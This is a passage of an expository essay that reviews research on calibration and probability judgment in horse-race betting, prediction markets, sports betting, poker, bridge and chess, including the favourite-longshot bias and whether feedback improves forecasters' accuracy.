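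Most of the bettors' estimates in this example are wrong for this race, but they are not systematically too high or too low. The bettors may still be well calibrated. In the ten-day rain example, Forecasters A and C disagreed every day because A had information that C lacked, yet both were perfectly calibrated. The less informed bettors' mistake is ignoring the price, from which they could have learned something about what the others know.

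Karl Whelan, an economist at University College Dublin, offers an explanation that combines disagreement among bettors with bookmakers who dislike risk. A bookmaker who accepts a $1 bet can lose $1 at even odds but $50 at 50/1. A cautious bookmaker therefore wants a higher average profit on longshots, and gets it from the customers who rate those horses most highly. The price is then biased even though bettors as a group are not. Snowberg and Wolfers think their results also count against explanations based on disagreement, since most of these predict the same exacta prices as the risk-loving model. This argument is weaker against Whelan's explanation, because the American compound bets came from pools, where no bookmaker sets the odds.

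Another possibility is that people judge a bet against the others on offer. The 1948 experimenters thought so, because the crossover between overvalued and undervalued gambles was near the middle of the range they had offered. Griffith's races don't fit this well, because the middle of the range at the track was about 9.5% and the crossover was at 16%. The crossover also barely moved between 1934, when bettors were poor, and 1947, when they were much better off. A related claim, that losing bettors turn to longshots in the last race of the day to win their money back, rested on small samples, and Snowberg and Wolfers found no significant sign of it.

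They did find, though, that an exacta with a middling chance compared with other exactas is not especially overpriced, even if a single horse with the same chance would be. People may be ranking the bets within each pool rather than estimating probabilities. If so, the bias is weak evidence of what probabilities they would give if asked.

### One million forecasts

Prediction markets cover far more subjects than horse race betting and don't take as large a cut. In October 2026, Justin Dickerson, Hila Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published a *PNAS* study of 1,014,122 forecasts from four platforms. People trade for real money on Polymarket and Kalshi and for play money on Manifold, while on Metaculus they submit probabilities without trading. The forecasts span ten years and twelve subject areas, with forecast periods from a few hours to several years.

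The market forecasts were very well calibrated overall. According to the abstract quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, broadly across the platforms and many of the subjects. The news site NEWSru.co.il adds, in *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), that the forecasts were already calibrated after a quarter of a contract's life. Calibration then had little room to improve, so later gains in accuracy came mainly from better discrimination, meaning that people got better at telling which events would happen.

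If forecasts on Manifold and Metaculus are also calibrated, then calibration doesn't require real money. But the study doesn't measure how much money helps, because the platforms differ in their questions and participants.

The forecasts were less reliable in some of the areas where people most want them. They were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events involving elections. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall figure. If a platform gives a 60% chance to each of 100 events in two different areas, and 50 happen in one area and 70 in the other, then 120 of the 200 events happen overall. That matches the 60% forecast, even though the forecasts were off by ten percentage points in each area.

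The published abstract states that good calibration gives no certainty about any single event. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, however, suggested that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed." Calibration alone can't support that claim, because Forecaster C was also calibrated even though its forecasts were uninformative.

A market can also be well calibrated overall and still have a favourite-longshot bias. SportsGameOdds' *Prediction Markets Beat Professional Forecasters* describes a University College Dublin study that found this bias on Kalshi. Cheap contracts won far less often than needed to break even after fees, while expensive ones made a small profit. If 5-cent contracts pay off 3% of the time, buyers lose 40% of their money on average before fees, even though the price is only two percentage points from perfect calibration.

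The Dublin study's data also show which trader posted each price and which accepted it. Both sides overpaid for cheap contracts, but those who accepted a posted price overpaid more. The result fits a model in which the traders who post prices are content with modest profits but slightly too optimistic about their own chances. Under that model, some traders do misjudge, including those who set the prices.

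### Do prices contain information?

Decker considers calibration a poor standard for judging prediction markets and compares their Brier scores with those of other forecasts. The markets consistently score better than all of these forecasts except sports betting odds, which are themselves market prices. This comparison is better evidence of the markets' value than a calibration chart, because the Brier score also depends on discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't.

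Whether market prices beat other forecasts depends on which forecast they are compared with. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) used five years of prices from seven of Kalshi's daily markets on the next day's highest temperature in American cities. After one hour of trading, the forecast implied by the prices had a typical error about 10% smaller than that of the best single public forecast. The public forecast later moved toward the market four times as far as the market moved toward it, so traders seem to have had information that the public forecast took longer to include.

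The results for elections were less favorable. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* analysis of the 2026 midterms, which found that markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators for most of the race. Markets did better near election day, when the polls were out of date. They can also do worse than a simple baseline, as Dudley and Magdaleno found for infectious diseases.

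Decker found no general tendency for markets with more money in them to be more accurate, although economists usually credit the money at stake for the information in prices. That comparison is hard to interpret, because people may prefer to bet on questions that are hard to forecast. Decker therefore also studied money that reached markets by luck. Suppose two people take opposite sides of an evenly priced election bet, and one of them otherwise bets on the weather and the other on basketball. The winner has more to spend and tends to spend it on familiar markets, so the election sends extra money to weather or basketball for reasons unrelated to how predictable either is. In the short run, such windfalls changed neither prices nor accuracy. Decker notes that the prospect of a large market may still lead people to invest in better forecasts, an effect that a sudden windfall wouldn't reveal.

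### What prices reveal about bettors

A market price gives more weight to traders who bet more money. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of Kalshi and Polymarket, the typical trade was for 40 contracts, but the largest 0.15% of trades made up about 15% of all contracts traded. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that 3% of traders produce the accuracy usually credited to the crowd. Prices can therefore be well calibrated almost regardless of how well calibrated the other 97% of traders are.

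A biased price doesn't prove that the traders are biased, either. In the two-horse example, bettors who were right on average produced a price almost nine points too low for the favourite. Snowberg and Wolfers say that prices can't be used to distinguish between models in which bettors differ from one another, so they describe a single typical bettor who may not resemble any real one.

If longshots lose 61 cents on the dollar year after year, the people who buy them either misjudge the chances or get something other than money from the bet. If the bias lasts for decades, too few bettors with enough money have found it worth correcting. But the odds don't show who placed the bets. The same people may have backed longshots all their lives without learning, or each may have learned to stop within a year while newcomers made the same mistake.

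## What experience does to individual bettors

Researchers can use betting accounts to follow one person from bet to bet, which market prices don't allow. The accounts can show whether people bet less or choose better bets as they gain experience. To learn whether people also judge probabilities better, researchers have to ask them for their estimates, because hardly any bettor writes probabilities down. Someone who gives up longshots after years of losses will lose less money, but may still believe that a 2% chance is a 5% chance.

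### Experienced bettors lose less

New Zealand's only licensed betting agency, the New Zealand Racing Board, took 5,136,660 fixed-odds bets between August 2006 and April 2009, and its records link each bet to an account. Fixed-odds bettors get the odds on offer when they bet, even if those odds change later. Losses averaged 14.4% overall, 9.8% on the half of the bets with the shortest odds and 19.0% on the other half. This difference is the usual favourite-longshot bias.

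When the customers are sorted into ten equal groups by how much they had bet, each more experienced group bets at shorter odds than the one before it and loses less. Experienced customers also do better than beginners who bet at similar odds, so avoiding longshots is only part of their advantage. The pattern appears even among the least active 30% of customers, who had bet less than NZ$40 each, so it isn't confined to professionals.

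Even the most experienced customers lost money on average. The 1% who bet the most money, at least NZ$52,712 each, lost 0.9%, although some of them made considerable profits. But the 1% who placed the most bets lost about 12%, which is not much better than the overall average. The number of bets is the better measure of feedback, since each bet has only one outcome, whatever its size. An extra 1,000 bets was associated with a drop of only 0.08 in the average odds, which were about 8.4. Low losses were therefore linked much more clearly to betting large sums than to long practice, and people who bet large sums may have been skilled from the start.

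### Learning or leaving

Average returns can rise with experience even if nobody learns. Suppose 100 people start betting, and half always lose 10 cents per dollar while the other half always lose 30. If half of the remaining worse bettors quit each year, the average loss falls from 20 cents in the first year to about 12 cents in the fourth. The New Zealand figures compare beginners with veterans, who may be different kinds of people, so they don't show whether bettors learned or the worse ones quit.

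Comparing bettors with their own earlier results helps, but it can mislead in the opposite direction. If beginners quit after an unlucky start, those who stay will have been luckier than average at first. Their later results will tend to be worse, even if their judgment stays the same or improves a little.

Bettors could also raise their returns by betting earlier, without becoming better calibrated. In *The Importance of Betting Early*, Innocenti, Nannicini and Ricciuti (2018) studied more than a million online bets on Italian football. After allowing for each person's ability and for learning during the season, they found that people did better when they bet longer before match day. They think the large amount of unreliable information on match day makes it harder to use simple methods of prediction.

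Experience may also change how much people risk. *Does betting experience matter in sequential risk taking in horse race wagering?* (2018) examined 5,217 bettors and found that inexperienced bettors took more risk after gains than experienced ones. Taking less risk may well save the experienced bettors money, but the Kelly formula shows that smaller stakes can also protect a bettor whose probabilities are wrong.

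### Kenyan bettors react to their results

The best account-level evidence that bettors respond to feedback comes from Kenya. Blumenstock and Olckers (2021), in *Gamblers Learn from Experience*, used mobile-money records from 58,215 smartphone owners who had paid a betting company. They focused on a popular weekend jackpot in which players predict the results (home win, away win or draw) of 17 football matches. Players win nothing unless they get at least 12 right, or 10 out of 13 in the midweek version. The difference between four and nine correct predictions is therefore some evidence of a player's skill but doesn't affect how much money the player has. They left out the weeks in which a player won a prize and compared each player's remaining weeks with one another.

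Some players seem to have more skill than others. Of the frequent players whose ability the researchers estimated, 47% did reliably better than guessing, which would be right one time in three.

When players' share of correct predictions was more than 10% above their own average, they were 2.8 percentage points more likely to play the next week than after an ordinary week, and when it was more than 10% below, they were 2.9 points less likely. Only 4 of the 32 academics and business professionals the researchers surveyed expected the effects to be equal, while 18 expected good results to have the larger effect.

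Equal responses fit a simple model of rational learning. Suppose a player has watched 100 matches and predicted 50 of them correctly, and so estimates their skill at 50%. If they then get $s$ of 17 jackpot matches right, Bayes' rule changes the estimate to

$$\frac{50+s}{117}.$$

Nine correct predictions raise it to 50.4%, and five lower it to 47.0%. Each additional correct prediction adds 0.85 percentage points, so good and bad news have equal weight.

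The timing fits the model less well. A result should affect the player's estimate almost as much after two weeks as after one, but the measured effect of a good week fell from 2.8 points to 1.1. This looks more like encouragement and disappointment than a lasting change of belief. A single week is also weak evidence of skill, because random guessing would get between five and six matches right on average, with the score typically varying by about two in either direction.

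Players who react strongly to bad results may stop playing and drop out of the data. Blumenstock and Olckers point out that this would make the response to bad results look smaller than it is. That strengthens the case that players respond to bad results, but it would also mean that their responses to good and bad results aren't really equal.

The results provide less evidence about whether bad bettors quit for good, because they measure good and bad weeks against each player's own average. Someone who guesses at random every week has roughly as many good weeks as bad ones. Kenyan players clearly adjust how often they bet, but the records don't contain their estimates of their chances, so we can't tell whether those estimates improved.

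### Did the odds at Wolverhampton reflect a hidden bias?

Johnson, O'Brien and Sung (2010), in *Assessing Bettors' Ability to Process Dynamic Information*, make the stronger claim that bettors develop well-calibrated judgments from outcomes alone. They studied 16,344 runners in 1,671 races at Wolverhampton, an English racetrack, between 1995 and 2000. A random draw decides which stall each horse starts from. Loose sand tended to collect near the inside rail and slow the horses there, so horses in the outer stalls had an advantage even though they ran further. The track's managers tried to remove this advantage by changing how they raked, watered and drained the surface. They never announced the changes to the raking, so most bettors could learn about them only from race results.

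The researchers compared how well the stalls alone predicted winners with how much the stalls added to a prediction based on the odds. They concluded that the odds reflected 98.36% of the stalls' predictive value. The figure was lowest, at 88%, in 1995, when the track was still fairly new, and was above 99% in 2000.

These percentages are far too favourable because they depend on a faulty baseline. Johnson and colleagues measure predictive value as an improvement on a model meant to give every horse in a race the same chance. They report a log-likelihood of −4,286.03 for that model, which is $1{,}671 \times \ln(1/13)$. So the baseline gives each horse a 1 in 13 chance in every race, although only 254 of the races had 13 runners. Most of the predictive value they credit to the stalls therefore comes from knowing how many horses are in the race, which the odds already reflect.

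Their estimates of the stall effect suggest that the odds reflected little of it. In their simplest model, a horse in the outermost of ten stalls was about 1.39 times as likely to win as a horse in the innermost. If the odds had fully reflected this advantage, the stall would have made no difference between two horses at the same odds. But for horses at the same odds, the ratio was still 1.35, and in 1995 it was about 2.4.

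From 1996 on, the effect in this model was much smaller and no longer statistically significant, even before allowing for the odds. The improvement after 1995 may therefore have happened because the managers reduced the bias, not because bettors learned about it. Johnson and colleagues also inferred bettors' judgments from the odds, so even if the odds had improved, they couldn't have told whether individual bettors had learned or had been replaced by better-informed ones.

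### Reading odds and predicting one's own returns

Experienced bettors seem to know what odds mean. Andersson and Nilsson (2015), in *Do Bettors Correctly Perceive Odds?*, asked 186 of them to convert betting odds into frequencies, and their answers were generally well calibrated. The researchers say this fits earlier findings that people judge probabilities accurately in tasks with constant and clear feedback. But the researchers didn't follow the bettors over time, so the bettors may have had this skill before they gained much experience.

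However, the bettors could not adjust their answers for the bookmaker's margin. The survey also found that they overestimated how much their profitable bets would vary from month to month.

Bettors may also know that horses at 4/1 win a little less than one race in five and still be too confident about the one they picked. In *It's a Sure Win!*, Chegere, Falco and colleagues tested this with regular sports bettors in Tanzania by comparing a sports bet with a lottery that had identical odds but was decided by drawing balls from an urn. The bettors were significantly more optimistic about the sports bet, although they were no more likely to win it. This is what one would expect if they overestimated their ability to predict sports.

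*Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025) measured optimism in 444 frequent American bettors. The participants linked their betting accounts, so the researchers could see nearly all their bets without relying on their memories. The median participant bet $153 a week across 17 or 18 bets. Before each of two 30-day periods, participants predicted how much they would win or lose for every $100 they bet. On average, they expected to roughly break even but lost $7.50. Paying them for accurate predictions didn't change their answers.

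A small misjudgment of probabilities can cause a loss of this size. When winning bets return $2 per dollar staked, a person who loses an average of 7.5 cents per dollar wins about 46% of the time, four percentage points below the 50% needed to break even.

Bettors who put a large share of their money on parlays, which pay only if several bets all win, were 18 cents per dollar more overoptimistic than those who put little on them. They lost much more, but their predictions didn't reflect the larger losses.

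Parlays cost more partly because the bookmaker's margin compounds. A bet with a 50% chance that pays $1.91 per dollar loses 4.5 cents on average. A parlay of four such bets has a 1 in 16 chance of paying $13.31, so it loses about 17 cents on average. Someone who expects to break even on both therefore overestimates the parlay's return by almost four times as much. Heavy parlay bettors were also more overoptimistic than others who bet at similar odds, so the long odds of parlays don't fully explain their overoptimism.

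The bettors remembered their past returns as worse than they were, so forgotten losses don't explain their optimism. To test whether accurate information would still help, Brown and colleagues showed a randomly chosen half of the participants their actual past returns and let them revise their predictions. For each cent by which actual returns were better or worse than remembered, participants raised or lowered their predictions by about 0.09 cents. But most of the optimism didn't come from errors of memory, so the information didn't reduce it. The most overoptimistic bettors didn't lower their predictions more than the others did.

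The researchers suggest that bettors remember their results but credit their wins to skill and blame their losses on bad luck. If so, more of the same outcome feedback won't help much. The message also compared people's memories of their results, not their earlier predictions, with what had happened. The performance feedback that Stone and Opel describe, which shows people that they have been overconfident, might have worked better.

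Drop-out could have affected this result in either direction. The study recruited people who still bet at least once a week. If the worst bettors had already quit, beginners may be even more overoptimistic than these participants. But if people quit once they realise that they lose money, a sample of active bettors will leave out those who learned the most. The study therefore shows that frequent bettors can remain overoptimistic despite a great deal of feedback, and leaves open how many others learned and left. (Few people left during the study itself. Of the 533 who completed the first survey, 447 went on to complete the other two and provide full betting records.)

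The American and Kenyan findings are compatible, because a bettor can skip a week after a bad result and still expect to break even when they return.

### Betting while stating probabilities

Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets*, tested in a Strasbourg laboratory whether bettors do better when they have to think about probabilities before betting. Everyone had to bet one token in every round, so drop-out cannot explain the results.

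The participants played 20 rounds in groups of eight. In each round, one of two equally likely colours won. The players bet in turn, each after seeing all the earlier bets and privately drawing a ball that had a 75% chance of matching the winning colour. Those who backed the winning colour divided all eight tokens equally.

In one version, 32 people only bet. In another, 32 people bet while 32 observers stated the probability of each colour. In the last, 32 people did both. Each statement earned

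$$0.15\,(1-q^2)\ \text{euros},$$

where $q$ is the probability the person gave to the losing colour. Here $q^2$ is the Brier score, so honest statements paid best on average.

By the end of every round, the eight balls together made one colour at least 90% likely. If six or fewer of the eight bets were on that colour, the researchers counted the round as showing a favourite-longshot bias.

| | People only bet | People bet while others stated probabilities | The same people did both |
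|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a favourite-longshot bias | 87.5% | 68.75% | 43.75% |
| Share of the available information that the odds reflected | 50% | 53% | 68% |
| Bets on the longshot against one's own ball, where possible | 10.6% | 11.5% | 3.1% |

When the same people did both, the bias appeared half as often as when people only bet. It still appeared in 44% of those rounds, despite the statement in the paper's abstract that it "does not exist" in that case.

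Koessler and colleagues think that people who only bet focus too much on a longshot's large payout and too little on its chance of winning. When two of the eight players back a colour that wins, each gets four tokens. But if the colour has only a 10% chance of winning, a bet on it returns 0.4 tokens on average, compared with 1.2 for a bet on the favourite. Bettors who also have to state the 10% chance can notice the mistake more easily.

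People who both bet and stated probabilities also gave more accurate probabilities than the observers did. They were off by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with 20 points for the observers, measured against the probability that someone who had seen all the balls would have calculated. One possible reason is that the observers learned too little from the bets because they expected more mistakes than the bettors made.

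The experiment is good evidence that the way people make a decision affects the bias, but weaker evidence about how they learn. Each version used different people, so it didn't show biased people improving. Those who stated probabilities were also paid for accuracy, so the benefit may have come partly from the payment. The researchers note that random betting would also produce a favourite-longshot bias, so stating probabilities may just have made people more careful. People who stated probabilities as well as betting also made one mistake more often. They wrongly followed the crowd against their own ball in 34% of the cases where they could have, compared with 22% for people who only bet.

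All four groups that did both had odds that reflected more information than those of any other group, though there were only four groups in each version. The people who only bet still showed the bias in nearly nine rounds out of ten, even though they learned the winning colour and their own earnings after every round. Twenty rounds is not much betting experience, but it was enough for the other groups to do much better.

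## Poker, bridge and chess players after years of feedback

Regular poker, bridge and chess players see thousands of results and face opponents who profit from their mistakes. Researchers have asked some of these players for estimates, but few of those asked were professionals. Liley and Rakow (2010), in *Probability estimation in poker*, tested 69 people they call moderately experienced, and the players in other such studies mostly came from clubs and open tournaments. Some of the heaviest online poker players may play for a living, but their records contain bets, not probabilities. Newall and Talberg, who interviewed 19 elite online professionals, note that there is little research on such players. Interviews can show how professionals think about probability, but not whether the hands they call 70% likely to win do so 70% of the time.

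### How much a poker result reveals

Most poker research uses Texas Hold'em. Two players start each hand with forced bets, the larger called the big blind. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer then turns up five shared cards in three stages. Before the first stage and after each one, players take turns to fold (give up the hand and their bets so far), call (match the current bet) or raise it. If at least two players remain at the end, they compare cards and the best hand wins the pot. If all but one fold, the last player wins the pot and can keep their cards hidden.

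Under these rules, players miss much of the feedback they could learn from. *Toward an understanding of the origins of the favourite-longshot bias* (Peirson, Vaughan Williams and colleagues, 2016) analysed 19 million online hands from six-player games. Players in the first seat to act folded about 80% of the time before any shared card appeared. Players often never learn whether a hand they folded would have won. When a bluff succeeds, the bluffer doesn't learn what the other players held, and they don't learn that it was a bluff.

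Luck also hides most of what the results could teach. Assume that a good player wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands on average, and that the result of a block of 100 hands has a standard deviation of 90 big blinds. (These are illustrative figures.) After $n$ blocks, the player's average result has a standard error of $90/\sqrt{n}$. It is two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck, when

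$$5 = 2 \times \frac{90}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = 36^2 = 1{,}296.$$

That is about 130,000 hands, or five years of play at 500 hands a week. The average low-stakes player in Peirson and colleagues' data played 437 hands, which gives a standard error of about 43 big blinds per 100 hands, more than eight times the advantage the player is trying to detect. Even after 130,000 hands, the player can tell from the total only that they win, not which of their judgments were wrong.

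Results from real two-player matches are similar. In *More skill, less bias?*, Lambrecht (2023) estimated skill from online matches in which both players start with the same number of chips and play until one has them all. A player one standard deviation more skilled than the opponent won 53.6% of standard matches and under 51% of fast ones. Detecting these advantages with the two-standard-error test would take about 770 standard matches or more than 10,000 fast ones. In roughly four months of records, the 200 most frequent low-stakes players of each format averaged 211 standard matches or 845 fast ones.

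### Estimating the chance of winning a hand

Players are nevertheless good at judging cards. In three studies, Liley and Rakow asked participants to estimate the probability of ending up with the best cards at the table, given only what a player knows early in a hand. Nobody can calculate this exactly in their head, but for more than five-sixths of the players, the correlation between estimates and true probabilities was above 0.8. When the researchers averaged the estimates for each hand, the correlation was 0.96.

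A high correlation doesn't guarantee calibration, but the players overestimated their chances only slightly, and mainly when the true chance was below 70%.

The poker players gave a little too much weight to their own two cards and too little to the number of opponents. This is an easy mistake to make because players can see their own strong cards but have to imagine the hands that might beat them. If a hand had an 80% chance of beating any one opponent, and these chances were independent, it would beat all five opponents only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the time.

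Measuring how much of this accuracy comes from experience requires comparing regular players with beginners. *Experienced poker players differ from inexperienced poker players in estimation bias* (Linnet, Gebauer and colleagues, 2010) made this comparison at Aarhus University in Denmark, but with only nine people. Five had played at least weekly for a year or more, and four knew the rules but had little or no experience. Each saw 50 hands with three shared cards showing and one opponent, picked one of ten probability ranges, and said whether they would play the hand. No money was at stake, and the players received no feedback.

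The experienced players' estimates were closer than the beginners' to the true probabilities, which came from a simulation of 10 million gambles. But on the hands they chose to play, the experienced players overestimated their chances by 6.6 percentage points, while the beginners underestimated theirs by 6.5. The study can't establish that experience caused either difference, because it had so few participants and all the experienced players were men and all the beginners were women.

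If the overestimation is real, the feedback may have caused it. Linnet and colleagues point out that experienced players may have won with such hands before because their opponents folded. Suppose a bet makes the opponent fold 30% of the time, and the player wins 45% of the remaining hands. The player then takes the pot 61.5% of the time. Someone who learns from pots won could come to think of this as a 60% hand, even though it wins only 45% of the time when the opponent doesn't fold.

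The choice of hands may also be a cause. People tend to play hands they have overestimated and fold hands they have underestimated, so their estimates can be too high on the hands they play even if they are right on average. This explanation doesn't fit the beginners, who made larger errors but underestimated played and folded hands about equally.

### Bets at low and high stakes

Peirson and colleagues looked for the favourite-longshot bias in poker players' decisions. Poker has no posted odds, so they used the order of play instead. Players who choose later have seen what others did, and they win more often. Among the players who don't make forced bets, the first to choose wins about 12% of hands and the last about 18%. The researchers treated the first to choose as the longshot and the last as the favourite, and compared games with a $1 big blind to games with a $10 big blind.

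At low stakes, players bet too little from the good seat compared with the bad one. They won 1.47 times as often from the last seat as from the first but put in only 1.39 times as much money. High-stakes players won 1.52 times as often and put in 1.62 times as much. Low-stakes players also called more often, and both folded and raised less. For the first seat, before any shared card appeared, the figures were:

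| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 80.2% | 6.8% | 12.9% |
| High stakes | 81.8% | 2.6% | 15.6% |

Low-stakes players raised less than high-stakes players. This fits the idea that they overestimate bad hands, and so call when they should fold, and underestimate good hands, and so call when they should raise. If they just enjoyed risk, they should have raised more. Their calls lost money on average from every seat, while high-stakes players' calls made money from every seat but the first.

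The difference between the two groups also grew as more cards and bets appeared. Peirson and colleagues conclude that low-stakes players have trouble processing the information, because a fixed tendency to distort probabilities would have had the same effect at every stage of a hand. That fits Liley and Rakow's finding that players pay too little attention to their opponents.

The researchers assume that high-stakes players play perfectly and use them as the standard. The data therefore show that low-stakes players are more biased than high-stakes ones, but not that high-stakes players are unbiased. Some high-stakes players clearly are biased, because those who bet more from the first seat than from the last earned about two-thirds of a big blind less per hand than the others, a shortfall similar to the one at low stakes.

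There are other possible explanations besides misperception here too. People who like seeing more cards will call with hands they know they should fold. Raising less can also make sense against opponents who rarely fold, since a raise then seldom wins the pot at once. Even if high-stakes players do judge hands better, they may not have learned to by playing. As with the New Zealand bettors who staked large sums, they may have been better from the start and moved up because they won.

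### Chasing losses

Long experience doesn't stop poker players from reacting to recent wins and losses. Eil and Lien (2014), in *Staying ahead and getting even*, studied frequent online poker players, who have much practice with probabilities. These players were more likely to keep playing and played more aggressively when they were behind in a session, and they reduced their effort and took less risk when ahead. *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* reports that experienced players also become less cautious after losing one big pot.

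Lambrecht tested each of the most frequent players separately and classified a player as a chaser if they were significantly less likely to end a session when behind. About 15% of the frequent low-stakes players were chasers, compared with 6.5% at high stakes. Chasers were more skilled and earned more than the players who showed no such pattern.

Chasing still seemed to cost them money. They won 53.8% of their matches when they weren't behind and 52.6% when they were. In a $3.50 match, the winner gets $7 minus the site's 20-cent fee, so a player has to win about 51.5% of the time to break even. The small drop in win rate therefore halves their average profit per match, from about 15.5 cents to 7.7.

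This estimate is fairly uncertain. When Lambrecht controlled for stakes, format and session length, the drop shrank from 1.1 percentage points to 0.8 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. The comparison also pools all the chasers, and the weaker ones are presumably behind more often, which would make results look worse when behind even if nobody's play changed. However, the players without a pattern showed no drop in the same comparison.

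A player who chases losses can know the exact chance of winning the next match and still care more about getting back to zero than about making the same amount of money from there. Some frequent players may also have an income target and stop for the day when they reach it. (The 2025 revision of Lambrecht's paper, *Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping*, uses the more neutral term "gain-exit behavior".) But Lambrecht also suggests that successful players may overestimate their ability to win their money back. Records of when players stop can't distinguish between these explanations.

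A study by Dertwinkel-Kalt, Kasinger and Schneider (2022) comes closer to isolating preferences, because the players knew the probabilities. It covers 4,450,585 choices in online poker between a safe "insurance" option and a gamble on winning or losing. The players strongly preferred skewed gambles, those with a small chance of a large gain.

For example, a 20% chance and an 80% chance of winning a pot of 100 chips have the same variance, but only the 20% chance offers an unlikely large gain. A player who likes skewness will therefore be keener to gamble at 20% and to take the insurance at 80%. This looks like overestimating longshots and underestimating favourites, although the player knows both probabilities. *Skewness Preferences*, a later version of the study, reports that this preference was strongest among experienced and unsuccessful players. Experience had evidently not removed it,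 and a player with perfectly calibrated beliefs could still lose money because of it.

### Forecasting bridge contracts

Bridge is better suited than poker to testing calibration, because every deal has the same kind of yes-or-no outcome. Two pairs of players first bid in an auction, which ends in a contract that commits one player, the declarer, to winning at least a certain number of the 13 rounds of play, called tricks. The players see within minutes whether the declarer makes the contract. They have good reason to think about the chances when bidding, since a contract is usually worth bidding if it is likely enough to succeed.

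In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren asked bridge players for the probability that the declarer would make the contract. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident. Keren linked good calibration to closely related questions, feedback and practice. Rain forecasting has all three, but a general-knowledge quiz, where the questions are unrelated and nobody gives the answers, has none of them.

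Krawczyk and Wilamowski repeated the experiment at four amateur tournaments in Warsaw (*Calibration and incentives*, 2022). After each auction, players privately wrote down the chance that the declarer would make the contract. The 190 players gave 2,318 forecasts, which averaged 69%. The forecasts were poorly calibrated. Declarers made about 40% of the contracts that players had called impossible or very unlikely, and only about 75% of those that players had called certain or nearly so.

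These forecasts were too extreme in both directions, like Forecaster B's in the rain example. The players probably read too much into their own cards and the bidding, and forgot how much the hidden cards could change the result. Wishful thinking doesn't explain the errors well, because declarers and defenders gave similar forecasts on average, even though declarers want the contract to succeed and defenders want it to fail.

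Paying for accuracy made no difference. At two of the tournaments, three randomly chosen players each got a fixed 100 zlotys (about 23 euros). At the other two, the three chosen players each got between 0 and 200 zlotys, depending on their Brier scores. Krawczyk and Wilamowski conclude that the players were limited by ability, not motivation, but concede that the payment may have been too small. The incentive was certainly small. If the prize fell linearly as the Brier score rose, a player who improved from 0.25 to 0.20 would add 10 zlotys to a prize that about one player in 13 received, for an average gain of less than one zloty.

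The Warsaw players at least partly met Keren's conditions. They had played many similar deals, and each had ended with a clear result. So these conditions don't guarantee good calibration, though more practice might have helped. Bridge players, like most bettors, rarely write down probabilities. This might also matter, though Keren's experts were calibrated and presumably rarely wrote them down either. Skill at the game therefore seems to help, perhaps because a strong player can picture more of the ways the missing cards could lie.

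### Predicting one's own results

Players are worse at predicting their own results than at judging cards. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, surveyed players at two casino poker tournaments in California, with entry fees of $10 or $20, and at a chess open in Sintra, Portugal. Before play, each player predicted what percentage of the field would finish below them. Poker players overestimated this figure by 10 percentage points in one tournament and 7 in the other, and chess players overestimated it by 7.

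The poker forecasts were also no better than guesses, explaining less than 1% of the variation in who did well. A single poker tournament depends so much on luck that even people who knew their own skill exactly couldn't have predicted much, so this doesn't show that the players lacked self-knowledge. But because the result was so hard to predict, most of them should have forecast a finish near the middle, and only about a third or fewer expected to be in the bottom half.

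Park and Santos-Pinto paid poker players for accurate forecasts, but the payment gave players little reason to be modest. Anyone who was off by more than about four or five percentage points got nothing. A player who thought every finishing position equally likely could therefore expect the same payment for predicting a flattering 90% as for predicting 50%.

In the second poker tournament, players could also take a certain $2 or bet on themselves. The bets included one that paid $4 for finishing in the top half and one that paid $20 for finishing in the top tenth. An average player could expect $2 from any of these options. Of the 140 people who chose, 48 took the $20 bet and six of them won it. The researchers count such choices as overestimation, but people who took the bet did no worse on average than if they had taken the certain $2, and it would appeal to anyone who likes a small chance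 of a large prize.

The chess evidence is stronger because chess players know much more about how they compare with one another. An Elo rating measures their strength, rising when they win and falling when they lose, and the organisers in Sintra posted everyone's rating at the door. Chess forecasts explained 39% of the variation in results. On average, players rated 100 points higher had errors about 3 percentage points smaller.

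Experience didn't have the same benefit. At a given rating, players who had entered more tournaments made somewhat larger errors, although with 49 players this could be chance. Park and Santos-Pinto also asked what share of the field had a lower rating, and the players' answers were close to the truth. But the players didn't make full use of this knowledge in their forecasts, since combining the answers with the forecasts predicted the results better than the forecasts alone.

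Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, found the same gap between knowledge and prediction at a bridge club. Over two months, competitive players predicted their results before each session and learned afterwards how they had done and how accurate their predictions had been. They knew how good they were compared with the other members, and their memory of past results was unbiased. Yet despite this feedback, they kept predicting better results than they got, especially the weaker players. Simons suggests that they expected to do better this time. The American sports bettors who stayed optimistic after being reminded of their actual returns may have thought the same.

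The largest study of this kind covers 3,388 rated chess players from 22 countries, with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. It is Heck, Benjamin and colleagues' *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (2025). On average, players put their ability 89 Elo points above their rating. The standard Elo formula gives the share of points that someone should score against an opponent rated $d$ points lower:

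$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

With $d = 89$, the expected score is 62.5%. The average player in effect expected to score about five points in eight games against someone with the same rating, when their ratings implied four.

Improvement can explain only a small part of the players' overconfidence. Ratings lag behind ability, so a child who improves quickly will be stronger than their rating for a while, and right to say so. But a year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed.

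Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, and top-rated players were calibrated. Luck may explain part of this difference. Some players have low ratings because of recent bad luck and are right to think they are better than their ratings, while some top-rated players have been lucky. This could make low-rated players look more overconfident than they are, and top-rated players less so. But this luck should largely cancel out across all players, so it can't account for the average overestimate of 89 points.

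### What feedback corrects, and for whom

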